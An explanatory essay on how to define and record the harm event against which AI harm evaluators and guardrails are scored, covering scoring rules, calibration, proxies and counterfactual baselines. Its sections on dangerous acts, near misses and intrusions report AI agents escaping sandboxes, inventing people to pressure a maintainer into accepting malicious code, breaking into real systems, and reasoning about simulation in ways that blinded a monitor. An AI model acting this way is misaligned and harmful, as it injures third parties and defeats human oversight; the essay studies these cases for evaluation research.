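# Defining the Harm Outcome Against Which Probability Estimates of Harm Are Scored

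## What a harm evaluator predicts and how its predictions are scored

A harm evaluator is a model, person or panel that estimates, before the outcome is known, the probability that an action, output or deployment will cause harm. It may be a program that checks each command an AI agent tries to run, or a group of specialists answering a survey about the year 2050. The estimate is a number between 0 and 1 for a harm event H, where H = 1 if the event happens and H = 0 if it does not. Statisticians have had good formulas for scoring these estimates since 1950, but the formulas require a record of H, and someone has to decide what goes into that record.

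### Scientist AI, a predictor with a guardrail

Scientist AI is one of the more fully worked-out designs for a harm evaluator. It is a project of LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. Its core model, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. The training data separate "X is true" from "someone claimed X", so that the model learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. No training signal depends on what happens in the world after the model issues a prediction. LawZero hopes that a model trained this way has no incentive to bias its estimates, including those of harm.

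A guardrail checks each of the Predictor's answers before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates how likely releasing that figure is to cause an outcome that the designers have marked as harmful. The estimate is 30%, far too high for a toxin, so the user receives only the word "noprediction". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The system withholds an answer whenever releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harmful outcome H, relative to abstaining, by a set amount α or more.

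LawZero mainly wants to use this technology to monitor other AI systems. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its research director describes a monitor that reads another system's actions and blocks the ones likely to cause harm. The first working products should appear in 2027, according to Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), so Scientist AI has no track record yet.

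*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) requires only that harm, H, be a yes-or-no variable. In its experiment, an agent plays a slot machine with ten arms, and the machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a fixed limit. Harm is easy to identify here because the setup defines it as a reward above the limit. The guardrail forbids any arm whose probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold C.

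Even here the choice of harm event matters, because a threshold that seems cautious for an explosion on a single pull can allow a high risk of an explosion during the game. With C = 0.1 the agent often blew itself up, although one version of the guardrail used the true probabilities and so made no errors. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls has a 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93% chance of exploding at some point in the game.

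Outside a slot machine, the harm outcome H has no ready-made one-line definition. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave H to the designer and call the choice an "important and very difficult normative question" that they do not resolve. They add that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure, meaning a capable system exploiting every gap in it, would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that H need not be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

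Leaving the definition of H to others is reasonable for a theorem, because the proof holds for any H that meets its conditions. The proof also measures danger by the probabilities of an ideal reasoner with the same data, so it uses no record of real injuries. Checking the evaluator from outside does require such a record, and the paper's examples of H are not yet specific enough to supply one. One example is a system that "meaningfully" reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Another is a concentration of resources in a single actor "beyond a specified threshold". A third is severe mental-health harm to N initially healthy users of a chatbot. The paper doesn't define "meaningfully" or "severe", or give values for the threshold or N.

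### Panels and risk assessments

Forecasting panels specify the harm more fully, but their definitions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports survey estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and 35% among the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defined catastrophic harm as something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its experts gave at least a 10% chance of such harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable because their death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000.

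Companies that assess a model before deployment face the same task with less guidance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act tells developers to estimate systemic risk by "state of the art" methods but does not define them.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average over all cases of (p − H)², the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome H. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. An evaluator who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the evaluator gave to what then happened. It is −ln p if harm occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, and again lower is better. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus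 uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Prophet Arena, a test of AI forecasters described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), also uses the Brier score.

Here are both scores for five invented actions of an office software agent.

| Action | Stated probability of harm | Harm on record? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
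|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a folder | 2% | No | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Install an update | 10% | No | 0.0100 | 0.11 |
| Restart a shared server | 30% | No | 0.0900 | 0.36 |
| Delete old customer records | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 | 0.51 |
| Email an invoice | 5% | Yes | 0.9025 | 3.00 |
| Average | | | 0.233 | 0.80 |

The invoice accounts for about three quarters of the total under either rule.

Squaring may look like an arbitrary choice, but it does real work. Suppose harm has probability q and the evaluator states p. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². The expected score is therefore

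q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the evaluator's estimate does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The evaluator therefore scores best on average by reporting the true probability q or, if q is unknown, its best estimate of q.

The plain gap |p − H|, which seems just as natural, has an expected value of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For q = 0.1, this equals 0.1 + 0.8p, which is smallest when p = 0. An evaluator who thinks an action has a one-in-ten chance of hurting someone would therefore get its best expected score by reporting no risk.

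A scoring rule is proper if no other probability has a better expected score than the one the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other probability has a worse one. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper.

The Brier and logarithmic scores can still rank inaccurate evaluators differently, and the disagreement is not small for rare harms. If the true probability of harm is 2% in every case, an evaluator that always predicts 0.1%, a twentyfold understatement, has an expected Brier score of 0.0200, while one that always predicts 5% has 0.0205. Lower is better, so the Brier score slightly favors the evaluator that understates the risk. Their expected logarithmic scores are 0.139 and 0.110, which clearly favor the other evaluator. The rankings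 differ because the Brier penalty for a missed harm can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero. More data would not resolve the disagreement, since different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even on infinitely many cases. The logarithmic score seems the better fit for an evaluator whose worst failure is a confident "safe" before a disaster, although a single prediction of 0% followed by harm makes the average infinite.

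### Calibration and base rates

An evaluator is calibrated if about one in ten of the cases to which it gives a 10% probability of harm turn out harmful, and likewise for every other probability it uses. The score for a single case is little evidence of this. Calibration has to be a property of groups of cases because, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) stress in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, we can observe the outcome of a single event but never its true probability.

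If an evaluator is calibrated, its probability estimates match the observed frequencies of harm, so a guardrail can apply its threshold to them as though they were true probabilities. But calibration is easy to achieve without distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions cause harm. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the harm event occurs, is then 1%, and an evaluator that assigns 1% to every action is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second evaluator assigns 40% to 20 of the actions, of which 8 prove harmful, and about 0.2% to the other 980, of which 2 do. It is also calibrated. A guardrail that blocks anything above 10% would stop 8 of the 10 harms using the second evaluator's estimates and none using the first's.

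The Brier score separates the two evaluators, at 0.0099 for the constant one and 0.0068 for the discriminating one, but both scores look very good next to the 0.25 that a constant 50% gets. When harm is rare, almost any evaluator looks good, and one that always says 0% scores 0.0100. Weather forecasters handle this by comparing forecasts with the base rate b. Always forecasting b gives a Brier score of b(1 − b). The Brier skill score, which *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses for its probability forecasts, is 1 minus the ratio of the evaluator's Brier score to b(1 − b). The constant evaluator has a skill of 0 and the discriminating one about 0.31.

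Calibration is also hard to check when harm is rare. If an evaluator correctly assigns a 1% probability of harm to each of a hundred cases, there is a 37% chance that it will see no harm. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a subtler problem with a perfectly calibrated forecaster who never gives the same probability twice. Each probability is then compared with a single outcome, so the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, and one strict measure of miscalibration stays at 1/9 or above however many cases are scored. The usual solution is to group nearby probabilities into bins, which works only if the bins contain enough harms to estimate how often harm occurs.

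### The outcome as an input

Every formula above takes H as an input. The Brier score, the logarithmic score and the definition of calibration don't test whether the 1s and 0s are right, but the results are very sensitive to them. Suppose the emailed invoice went to the wrong customer, who deleted it unread. The table counts that as harm. If a reviewer counts it as harmless, that one change lowers the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.053 and raises the skill score from 0.03 to 0.67, even though the evaluator's predictions are the same.

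When a forecast concerns a single event, the ranking of forecasters can depend on how the outcome is judged. If the AI-driven event in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey happens by 2050, the median forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.09 for the superforecasters, 0.14 for the experts and 0.42 for the public. If it does not, the order reverses: 0.12 for the public, 0.38 for the experts and 0.49 for the superforecasters. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. After a deadly blackout, it may take a long inquiry to decide whether AI "drove" it.

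A question about regulation in the same survey has already produced a borderline case. It asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released.

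Filling in the column of 1s and 0s for the chatbot that might do severe mental-health harm to N users requires several decisions. Someone must first choose the event, which could be a dangerous message, a hospital admission or a death. Because some of the users would have fallen ill anyway, someone must also choose a state of affairs to compare with. The result needs a scale, which can be either a yes or no, with a cut-off for "severe" and a value for N, or a measure on which ten admissions count for more than one. Written rules, called the resolution criteria, must set the deadline, the admissible evidence and how to treat users who can no longer be traced. Finally, a resolver, the person, committee or program that applies those rules, reads each case and enters a label, which may not match what happened to the user.

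## Choosing the event to record: harmful text, dangerous act, near miss or injury

An AI system usually hurts someone in stages. It produces a harmful output, such as instructions for making a poison, and then the system or a user acts on it. The act may fail, which makes it a near miss, or it may cause an injury or loss, which someone may or may not trace back to the system. An evaluator can record harm as a 1 at any of these stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, which points to recording the injury, though some legal definitions are narrower and require physical harm. Most AI evaluations instead record the text or the act, which are easily observed proxies for the harm that matters.

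### Harmful text

Harmful text is the easiest event to record, because a tester can label a reply as soon as it appears. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,100 replies from 11 model configurations to 100 harmful requests. Human reviewers scored each reply from 1 to 10, and 7 or more counted as unsafe. Plain requests drew unsafe replies 4.9% of the time, compared with 58.8% for Actor, an attack method that works over several turns of conversation. The base rate therefore depends heavily on how hard testers try to get an unsafe reply, and neither figure estimates the rate for ordinary users.

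Automated labeling is cheap but can be unreliable. GPT-4o agreed with the human reviewers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. LlamaGuard3-8B, a small model trained specifically to detect unsafe text, scored about zero.

Text is also the event furthest from an injury. An unsafe reply may be wrong, or may repeat a textbook, or the reader may do nothing with it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, try to narrow this gap by splitting harmfulness into parts. Their benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines, and each answer gets the score

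S = H_q × R × (E + N)/8.

H_q is the severity of the hazard in the question, graded from 1 to 5, unlike the yes-or-no harm event H. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E (1 to 4) is executability, or how complete and workable the instructions are. N (1 to 4) is net-new risk, or how much the answer adds to what a reader could find and piece together from public sources.

The experts, three doctoral candidates, agreed more when they scored executability and net-new risk separately than when they gave a single overall rating of harmfulness. They rated answers to 173 questions and spent an average of almost an hour and a half on each answer. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (again 1 for perfect and 0 for chance), was 0.81 for executability, 0.77 for net-new risk and 0.57 for the overall rating. Raters who must give one number weigh executability and risk differently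 when an answer is detailed but trivial, or alarming but useless.

The formula that recombines the parts is more questionable. A nearly worthless answer to a level-5 question, with E = N = 1, scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25, while a complete and novel answer to a level-1 question scores only 1. Because E and N are added, workable instructions that anyone can find online (E = 4, N = 1) score the same as novel ones that nobody could follow (E = 1, N = 4). Neither seems likely to add much harm, and multiplying E by N would score both lower than a balanced answer. The automated version of the score agrees well with the experts (weighted kappa 0.77), but the experts were also rating text, so this agreement is not evidence that high-scoring answers hurt more people.

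### Dangerous acts

A dangerous act is a step closer to injury than harmful text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a version of Anthropic's strongest public model that only approved organizations can use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. Logs record such acts immediately, and a few hundred scenarios are enough to measure the rate. But no one is injured in a sandbox, and the new model was also more likely than other recent Claude models to state that it suspected a test, so it may behave differently elsewhere.

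Two tests of dangerous acts can also rank models differently. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for eight of its models on two simulations. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and the other was a set of coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5.1 committed a severely harmful act in 33% of runs of the first and tried to leave the sandbox in 0% of runs of the second. Sonnet 4.6 had the worst rate on the second test, 70%, and a middling 27% on the first. Across all eight models the rank correlation between the two sets of rates is exactly zero. Eight models are too few to show that the tests are unrelated, and Anthropic also doubts how precisely the tests order the models. Still, an evaluator's good score on one test would give little reason to trust that evaluator on the other.

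Rates in real use are far lower, partly because the tests are designed to provoke the behavior. Anthropic found certain unsafe acts by its models in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That figure depends on how well the monitor detects such acts. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of a real attack by Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which made the monitor less likely to flag its actions. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

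### Near misses

A near miss is a dangerous act in the real world that could have caused an injury or loss but did not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded several in July 2026, when it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with open internet access and the developers' safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, nine of which used Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

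Near misses are more informative than sandbox results because the targets and the defenses are real. But if maintainers become more careful, the same behavior by the same agents will produce more near misses and fewer injuries, so the count could rise while harm falls. Someone must also decide how close to injury an act must come to count as a near miss, since a message that its recipient deletes unread and a malicious file that a suspicious recipient opens in a secure environment are both failures. Failed acts also leave few traces. AISI learned of these near misses because its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, three days after the behavior began.

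### Injury or loss, and its attribution

The last event in the chain is the loss itself. After a similar incident at OpenAI, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models broke into the real systems of three organizations. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and it used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's infrastructure. In another, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

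These losses were real but not easy to see. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two victims it had reached by then had noticed nothing. The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which turned up in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anyone scoring an evaluator on these runs before August would have recorded the January intrusion as harmless.

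Attribution adds more delay and another source of error. Anthropic could trace the intrusions to its models because it had kept the transcripts, which a victim with an unexplained login would not have. Its account of the cause then changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access while their instructions said they had none. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A harm event worded as "a loss caused by model misalignment" would have resolved as no in July and yes in September.

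### How many cases each event needs

Measuring a base rate takes at least ten events, and even ten give an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 18.4 for the expected count. At a base rate b, an investigator needs 10/b cases to expect ten events, which is 1,000 cases at 1 in 100 and a million at 1 in 100,000. A sample of that size will still yield fewer than ten events about 46% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least ten, the investigator needs about 15.7/b cases, which is 1,570 and 1.57 million at those two rates. An office agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need more than four years to supply 1.57 million cases, and it would almost certainly be replaced before then.

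The examples above compare as follows.

| Event recorded | Observed rate | Cases needed to expect ten | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reply to a plain harmful request | 4.9% | 204 | None |
| Use of outside credentials or files in a weakened sandbox | 3.1% | 323 | None |
| Run with unsanctioned action on the live internet | 10 in 122 | 122 | Up to three days |
| Run with a real intrusion | 6 in 141,006 | 235,000 | Three months or more |

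The rows come from different models and setups, so dividing one rate by another would not give the chance that an act leads to a loss. The last row is also optimistic, because four of the six intrusions hit the same company through the same coincidence of names. Counting those four as one leaves three independent incidents, and at that rate ten would take about 470,000 runs.

A short record without harm is weak evidence of safety. AISI found no real-world harm in 122 runs, but there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none even if the true rate had been 2.4% per run.

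Early events happen often enough to score an evaluator this month, but injuries, the outcome we care about, accumulate too slowly. Recording the early event is reasonable if it stands in for the injury well enough. Medical researchers have tested that assumption more thoroughly than AI researchers have, with some bad results.

### Irregular heartbeats and hospital bills

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation. Extra beats therefore looked like an excellent proxy for sudden death, and drugs that suppressed them should have saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether they did.

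CAST enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main comparison. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients then received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The trial's final report, by Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), counted 63 deaths on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on placebo (3.5%) after an average of ten months. The investigators had stopped both drugs early, after an interim analysis in 1989. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992 for much the same reason, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

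The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats, the proxy, in every patient who entered the comparison, but they still more than doubled the death rate. Extra beats are associated with a higher risk of death in untreated patients, but the drugs set off fatal rhythm disturbances by another route. A developer who trains a model until its unsafe replies disappear should worry about the same problem, because a link between text and injury measured before training may not hold afterward.

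The second case involves no treatment. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the sickest patients, but its makers had trained it to predict next year's medical costs. The team compared its risk scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. It predicted costs well for both groups. Yet among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same level of illness, Black patients had cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had poorer access to care.

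The team then trained new predictors on the same data with different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Checking the original program against costs would not have revealed the problem, however large the check.

The work described here includes no comparable test of harmful text. Lin and colleagues and Li and colleagues check automated scores against human ratings of text. Testing whether the scores predict harm in use would require comparing them with what later happened to users of the same systems. Anthropic's intrusions allow a crude comparison of this kind for its pre-release audits, which cover other behavior as well as text. Nothing in the audits led Anthropic to expect misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution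 within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### What a proxy must satisfy

Write A for the proxy event and x for everything the evaluator knows about a case. Let s(x) be the chance of harm if A happens and r(x) the chance of harm if it does not. Then

P(H | x) = r(x) + [s(x) − r(x)] × P(A | x).

If s and r are the same for every kind of case, and s is larger than r, the probability of harm rises linearly with the probability of the proxy. An evaluator that ranks cases correctly on A then also ranks them correctly on H, and a simple rescaling turns calibrated estimates of A into calibrated estimates of H. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a similar condition for medical trials in 1989.

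When s varies, an evaluator can score perfectly on the proxy and still be bad at estimating harm. Suppose an office agent has a 20% chance of breaking a rule when it tidies files and a 2% chance when it makes payments. If 1% of filing violations and 50% of payment violations hurt someone, and no harm occurs without a violation, the probability of harm is 0.2% for filing and 1% for payments. An evaluator that reports 20% and 2% is perfectly calibrated on violations but ranks the two tasks in the wrong order for harm. A guardrail that applied a 10% threshold to these estimates would block the filing and allow the payments.

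Both medical cases violate the condition. In the hospital data, the relation between cost and illness differed between Black and white patients. In CAST, the drugs raised r, the chance of dying without the extra beats. The second failure is harder to anticipate because s and r may look stable until someone acts on the proxy, as a guardrail does every time it blocks something.

### Checking a proxy on a subsample

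Estimating s and r requires following a random sample of cases to see whether the harm that matters occurs. The sample has to include cases in which the proxy did not occur. Investigators tend to skip these cases because they look safe, but they usually make up most of the total.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and a monitor flags 1,000 of them. Investigators follow up 500 of the flagged actions and find that 25 caused harm, so s is about 5%. They also follow up 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged actions and find 2 harms, so r is about 0.1%. At these rates, there would be 50 harms among all the flagged actions and 99 among all the unflagged ones. Flagged actions are about fifty times as likely to cause harm, but about two thirds of the harms come from unflagged actions. The estimate for unflagged actions is very rough, because finding 2 harms in the sample is consistent with about 12 to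 360 in the full set. Most of any extra effort should therefore go into investigating unflagged actions.

The investigators can also use the same sample to score the evaluator directly. Each flagged action represents 2 actions and each unflagged one represents 49.5, so they use those numbers as weights when averaging the squared errors to estimate the Brier score against real harm. They should also compare s across types of action, as the filing and payments example suggests, and repeat the exercise whenever the model or its guardrail changes.

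If injuries are too rare even for this, investigators can estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results. Suppose 1 in 10 unsafe outputs leads to a dangerous act, 1 in 50 dangerous acts becomes a near miss or worse, and 1 in 200 of those injures someone. An unsafe output then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an injury. To expect ten events at each step, investigators would need 100 outputs, 500 acts and 2,000 near misses or injuries. To expect ten injuries by following outputs from start to finish, they would need a million outputs. The multiplication is valid only if the cases studied at each step resemble those that the previous step produces. Acts that testers provoke in a sandbox may not resemble those that follow from ordinary use, and collecting 2,000 real near misses would take a long time.

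## Deciding what harm is measured against

Suppose an office agent updates a server, and an hour later the disk fails and destroys a customer database. The disk may have been about to fail anyway. Before entering a 1 for harm, a resolver has to compare the result with some other state of affairs, the baseline, and find that someone is worse off. Whether the same facts count as harm can depend on which baseline the resolver uses.

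Philosophers have not agreed on a baseline for harm. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg treated harm as a setback to a person's interests, which leaves open where those interests would otherwise have stood. Ben Bradley reviewed the answers in 2012, called the concept of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble", and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions (quoted in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, 2022). The definition of a harm event still has to name a baseline, even if the philosophical question remains unsettled, because otherwise each resolver will pick one.

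### The main baselines

The person's earlier state is the easiest baseline to apply, because a resolver can observe the person both before and after. If a chatbot's users were well in January and in hospital in March, they are worse off. Bengio and colleagues' mental-health example relies partly on this baseline, since it counts only users who were healthy at the start. But the baseline gives wrong answers when people's condition would have changed anyway. A drug that gives a dying patient two extra years would count as harmful, because the patient still ends up worse than on the day of the prescription. A tutoring program that stops a child from learning to read would count as harmless, because she could not read before.

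Comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise gets both cases right. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe this as the most widely accepted account of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Their best argument for it concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% either way, but treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated. In the paper's model, 10% of all patients would have lived untreated but are killed by treatment 2.

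The account has trouble with preemption, where one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The account implies that the heart attack did him no harm because he would have died anyway, which seems absurd. By the same logic, if two agents are each about to leak the same file, neither does harm by leaking it. The account also treats a failure to benefit someone as harm. If Batman thinks of giving Robin golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but few people would say that Batman harmed him.

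Richens and colleagues repair the preemption case by counting only an action's direct effect and ignoring its effect on the rival cause. This repair doesn't work in every case. In one example, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from taking $2. In another, a bystander shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The two examples have the same causal structure, but the theft seems harmful and the shooting does not. Richens and colleagues therefore use the direct effect for the theft and the total effect for the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this choice lets a modeler tailor the verdict, and a resolver with the same freedom would be a poor source of labels.

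Beckers and colleagues prefer to measure harm against what is normal or owed, which they represent as a default level of well-being, d. An action harms someone if it leaves them below d and if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused that result instead of a better one. Their test for causation allows some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman, he would have survived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Robin is not harmed by going without golf clubs he was not owed, but he would be harmed if he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season.

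The drawback is that someone has to set d. If d follows local custom, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in much of Europe. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, but a scored forecast needs resolution criteria that fix d in advance. A fixed d can also miss harm. If d is a comfortable income, a thief who takes a million dollars from a billionaire does no harm, because the billionaire is still far above d. Setting d at what the billionaire owned before the theft solves this, but it brings back the earlier-state baseline.

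Doing nothing suits a guardrail well, since refusing to act is usually possible and an experimenter can run it as a control group. Richens and colleagues allow for this with a default action a₀, such as a placebo or standard clinical practice. The expected harm of an action a is the average of

max(0, U(a₀) − U(a)),

where U is the person's utility, so gains count as zero and do not cancel losses. Beckers and colleagues reply with a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula compares the prescription with itself and returns zero. Inaction is not always innocent either. A hospital monitor that ignores a failing heartbeat could never do harm if the baseline were a monitor that does nothing.

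Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that harm needs no such comparison. In her example, a rich man drops gold from a plane onto an island, and a piece breaks an islander's arm. The islander is better off overall, but the rich man still broke his arm. On accounts like this, an action does harm by causing a bad condition such as pain, injury or death. A life-saving operation then harms the patient by cutting her open, so the record would need a separate column for benefits.

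A case from Beckers and colleagues shows how much the verdicts can differ. A self-driving car is on course to hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Bob's condition can be scored as 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car.

| Baseline | Bob's condition there | Did the car harm Bob? |
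|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 1 | Yes |
| The car does nothing | 0 | No |
| The car alerts Bob, who claims he would have swerved clear | 1 | Yes |
| Bob is owed a safe journey | 1 | Yes, though the manufacturer can reply that inaction was worse |
| No baseline | – | Yes |

The second and third rows both describe what would have happened otherwise, but they differ because "otherwise" does not specify which alternative the car should have taken. The definition of a harm event that uses this baseline must therefore state the alternative.

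### Why nobody can look up a counterfactual harm

Naming the alternative still does not make the harm observable. Suppose 10% of people get a bad result when an agent acts and 8% when it does not. Let h be the share who get a bad result only if the agent acts (the people it harms), s the share who get one only if it does not act (the people it saves), and b the share who get one either way. Then

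h + b = 0.10

s + b = 0.08.

Two equations are not enough to determine three unknowns, but subtracting one from the other gives h − s = 0.02, so the share of people the action harms is 2 percentage points larger than the share it saves. Since h = 0.10 − b and b must lie between 0 and 0.08, the share harmed can be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The two extremes for 1,000 people are as follows.

| | Least harm | Most harm |
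|---|---|---|
| Harmed by the action | 20 | 100 |
| Saved by the action | 0 | 80 |
| Bad result either way | 80 | 0 |
| Fine either way | 900 | 820 |
| Bad results if the agent acts | 100 | 100 |
| Bad results if it does not | 80 | 80 |

A randomized trial puts each person in one group, so it can estimate only the last two rows. A trial with a million people would measure the 10% and the 8% more precisely but leave the range just as wide. In general, if the rate of bad results is p₁ with the action and p₀ without it,

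max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The upper limit holds because a person harmed by the action must have a bad result with it and be fine without it.

A resolver who examines one injured person faces the same uncertainty. The chance that this person would otherwise have been fine is h/0.10, which could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Even the argument from the two treatments depends on information that no trial provides. Both treatments have a 20% death rate, compared with 50% without treatment, so the formula gives a range of 0% to 20% harmed for each. Richens and colleagues can assign 0% to one and 10% to the other only because they stipulated how each treatment works.

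Further assumptions or data do narrow the range.

| Added to the trial | Share harmed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% to 10% |
| The action never saves anyone | 2% |
| No hidden factor affects a person's results | 9.2% |
| Everyone's risk is between 2% and 98%, with or without the action | 3.9% to 9.7% |
| Half the people have risks of 15% with the action and 5% without; the other half, 5% and 11% | 5% to 10% |
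| When people choose for themselves, half choose the action and 3% in all get a bad result | 7% to 10% |

The 9.2% row and the row below it use models in which a person's result stays partly random even when every cause is known. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that this randomness alone does not change the original range, but that adding assumptions about hidden causes narrows it. If there are no hidden causes, the two results are independent, and the share harmed is 0.10 × 0.92 = 9.2%. The table's two point estimates, 2% and 9.2%, fit the same trial equally well.

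In the last row, 10% of people would have a bad result if everyone took the action, but only 3% do when people choose for themselves. Their choices can prevent a bad result only for people whom the action would harm, so these people must make up at least 7% of the population. This holds if the people who choose and the people in the trial come from the same population.

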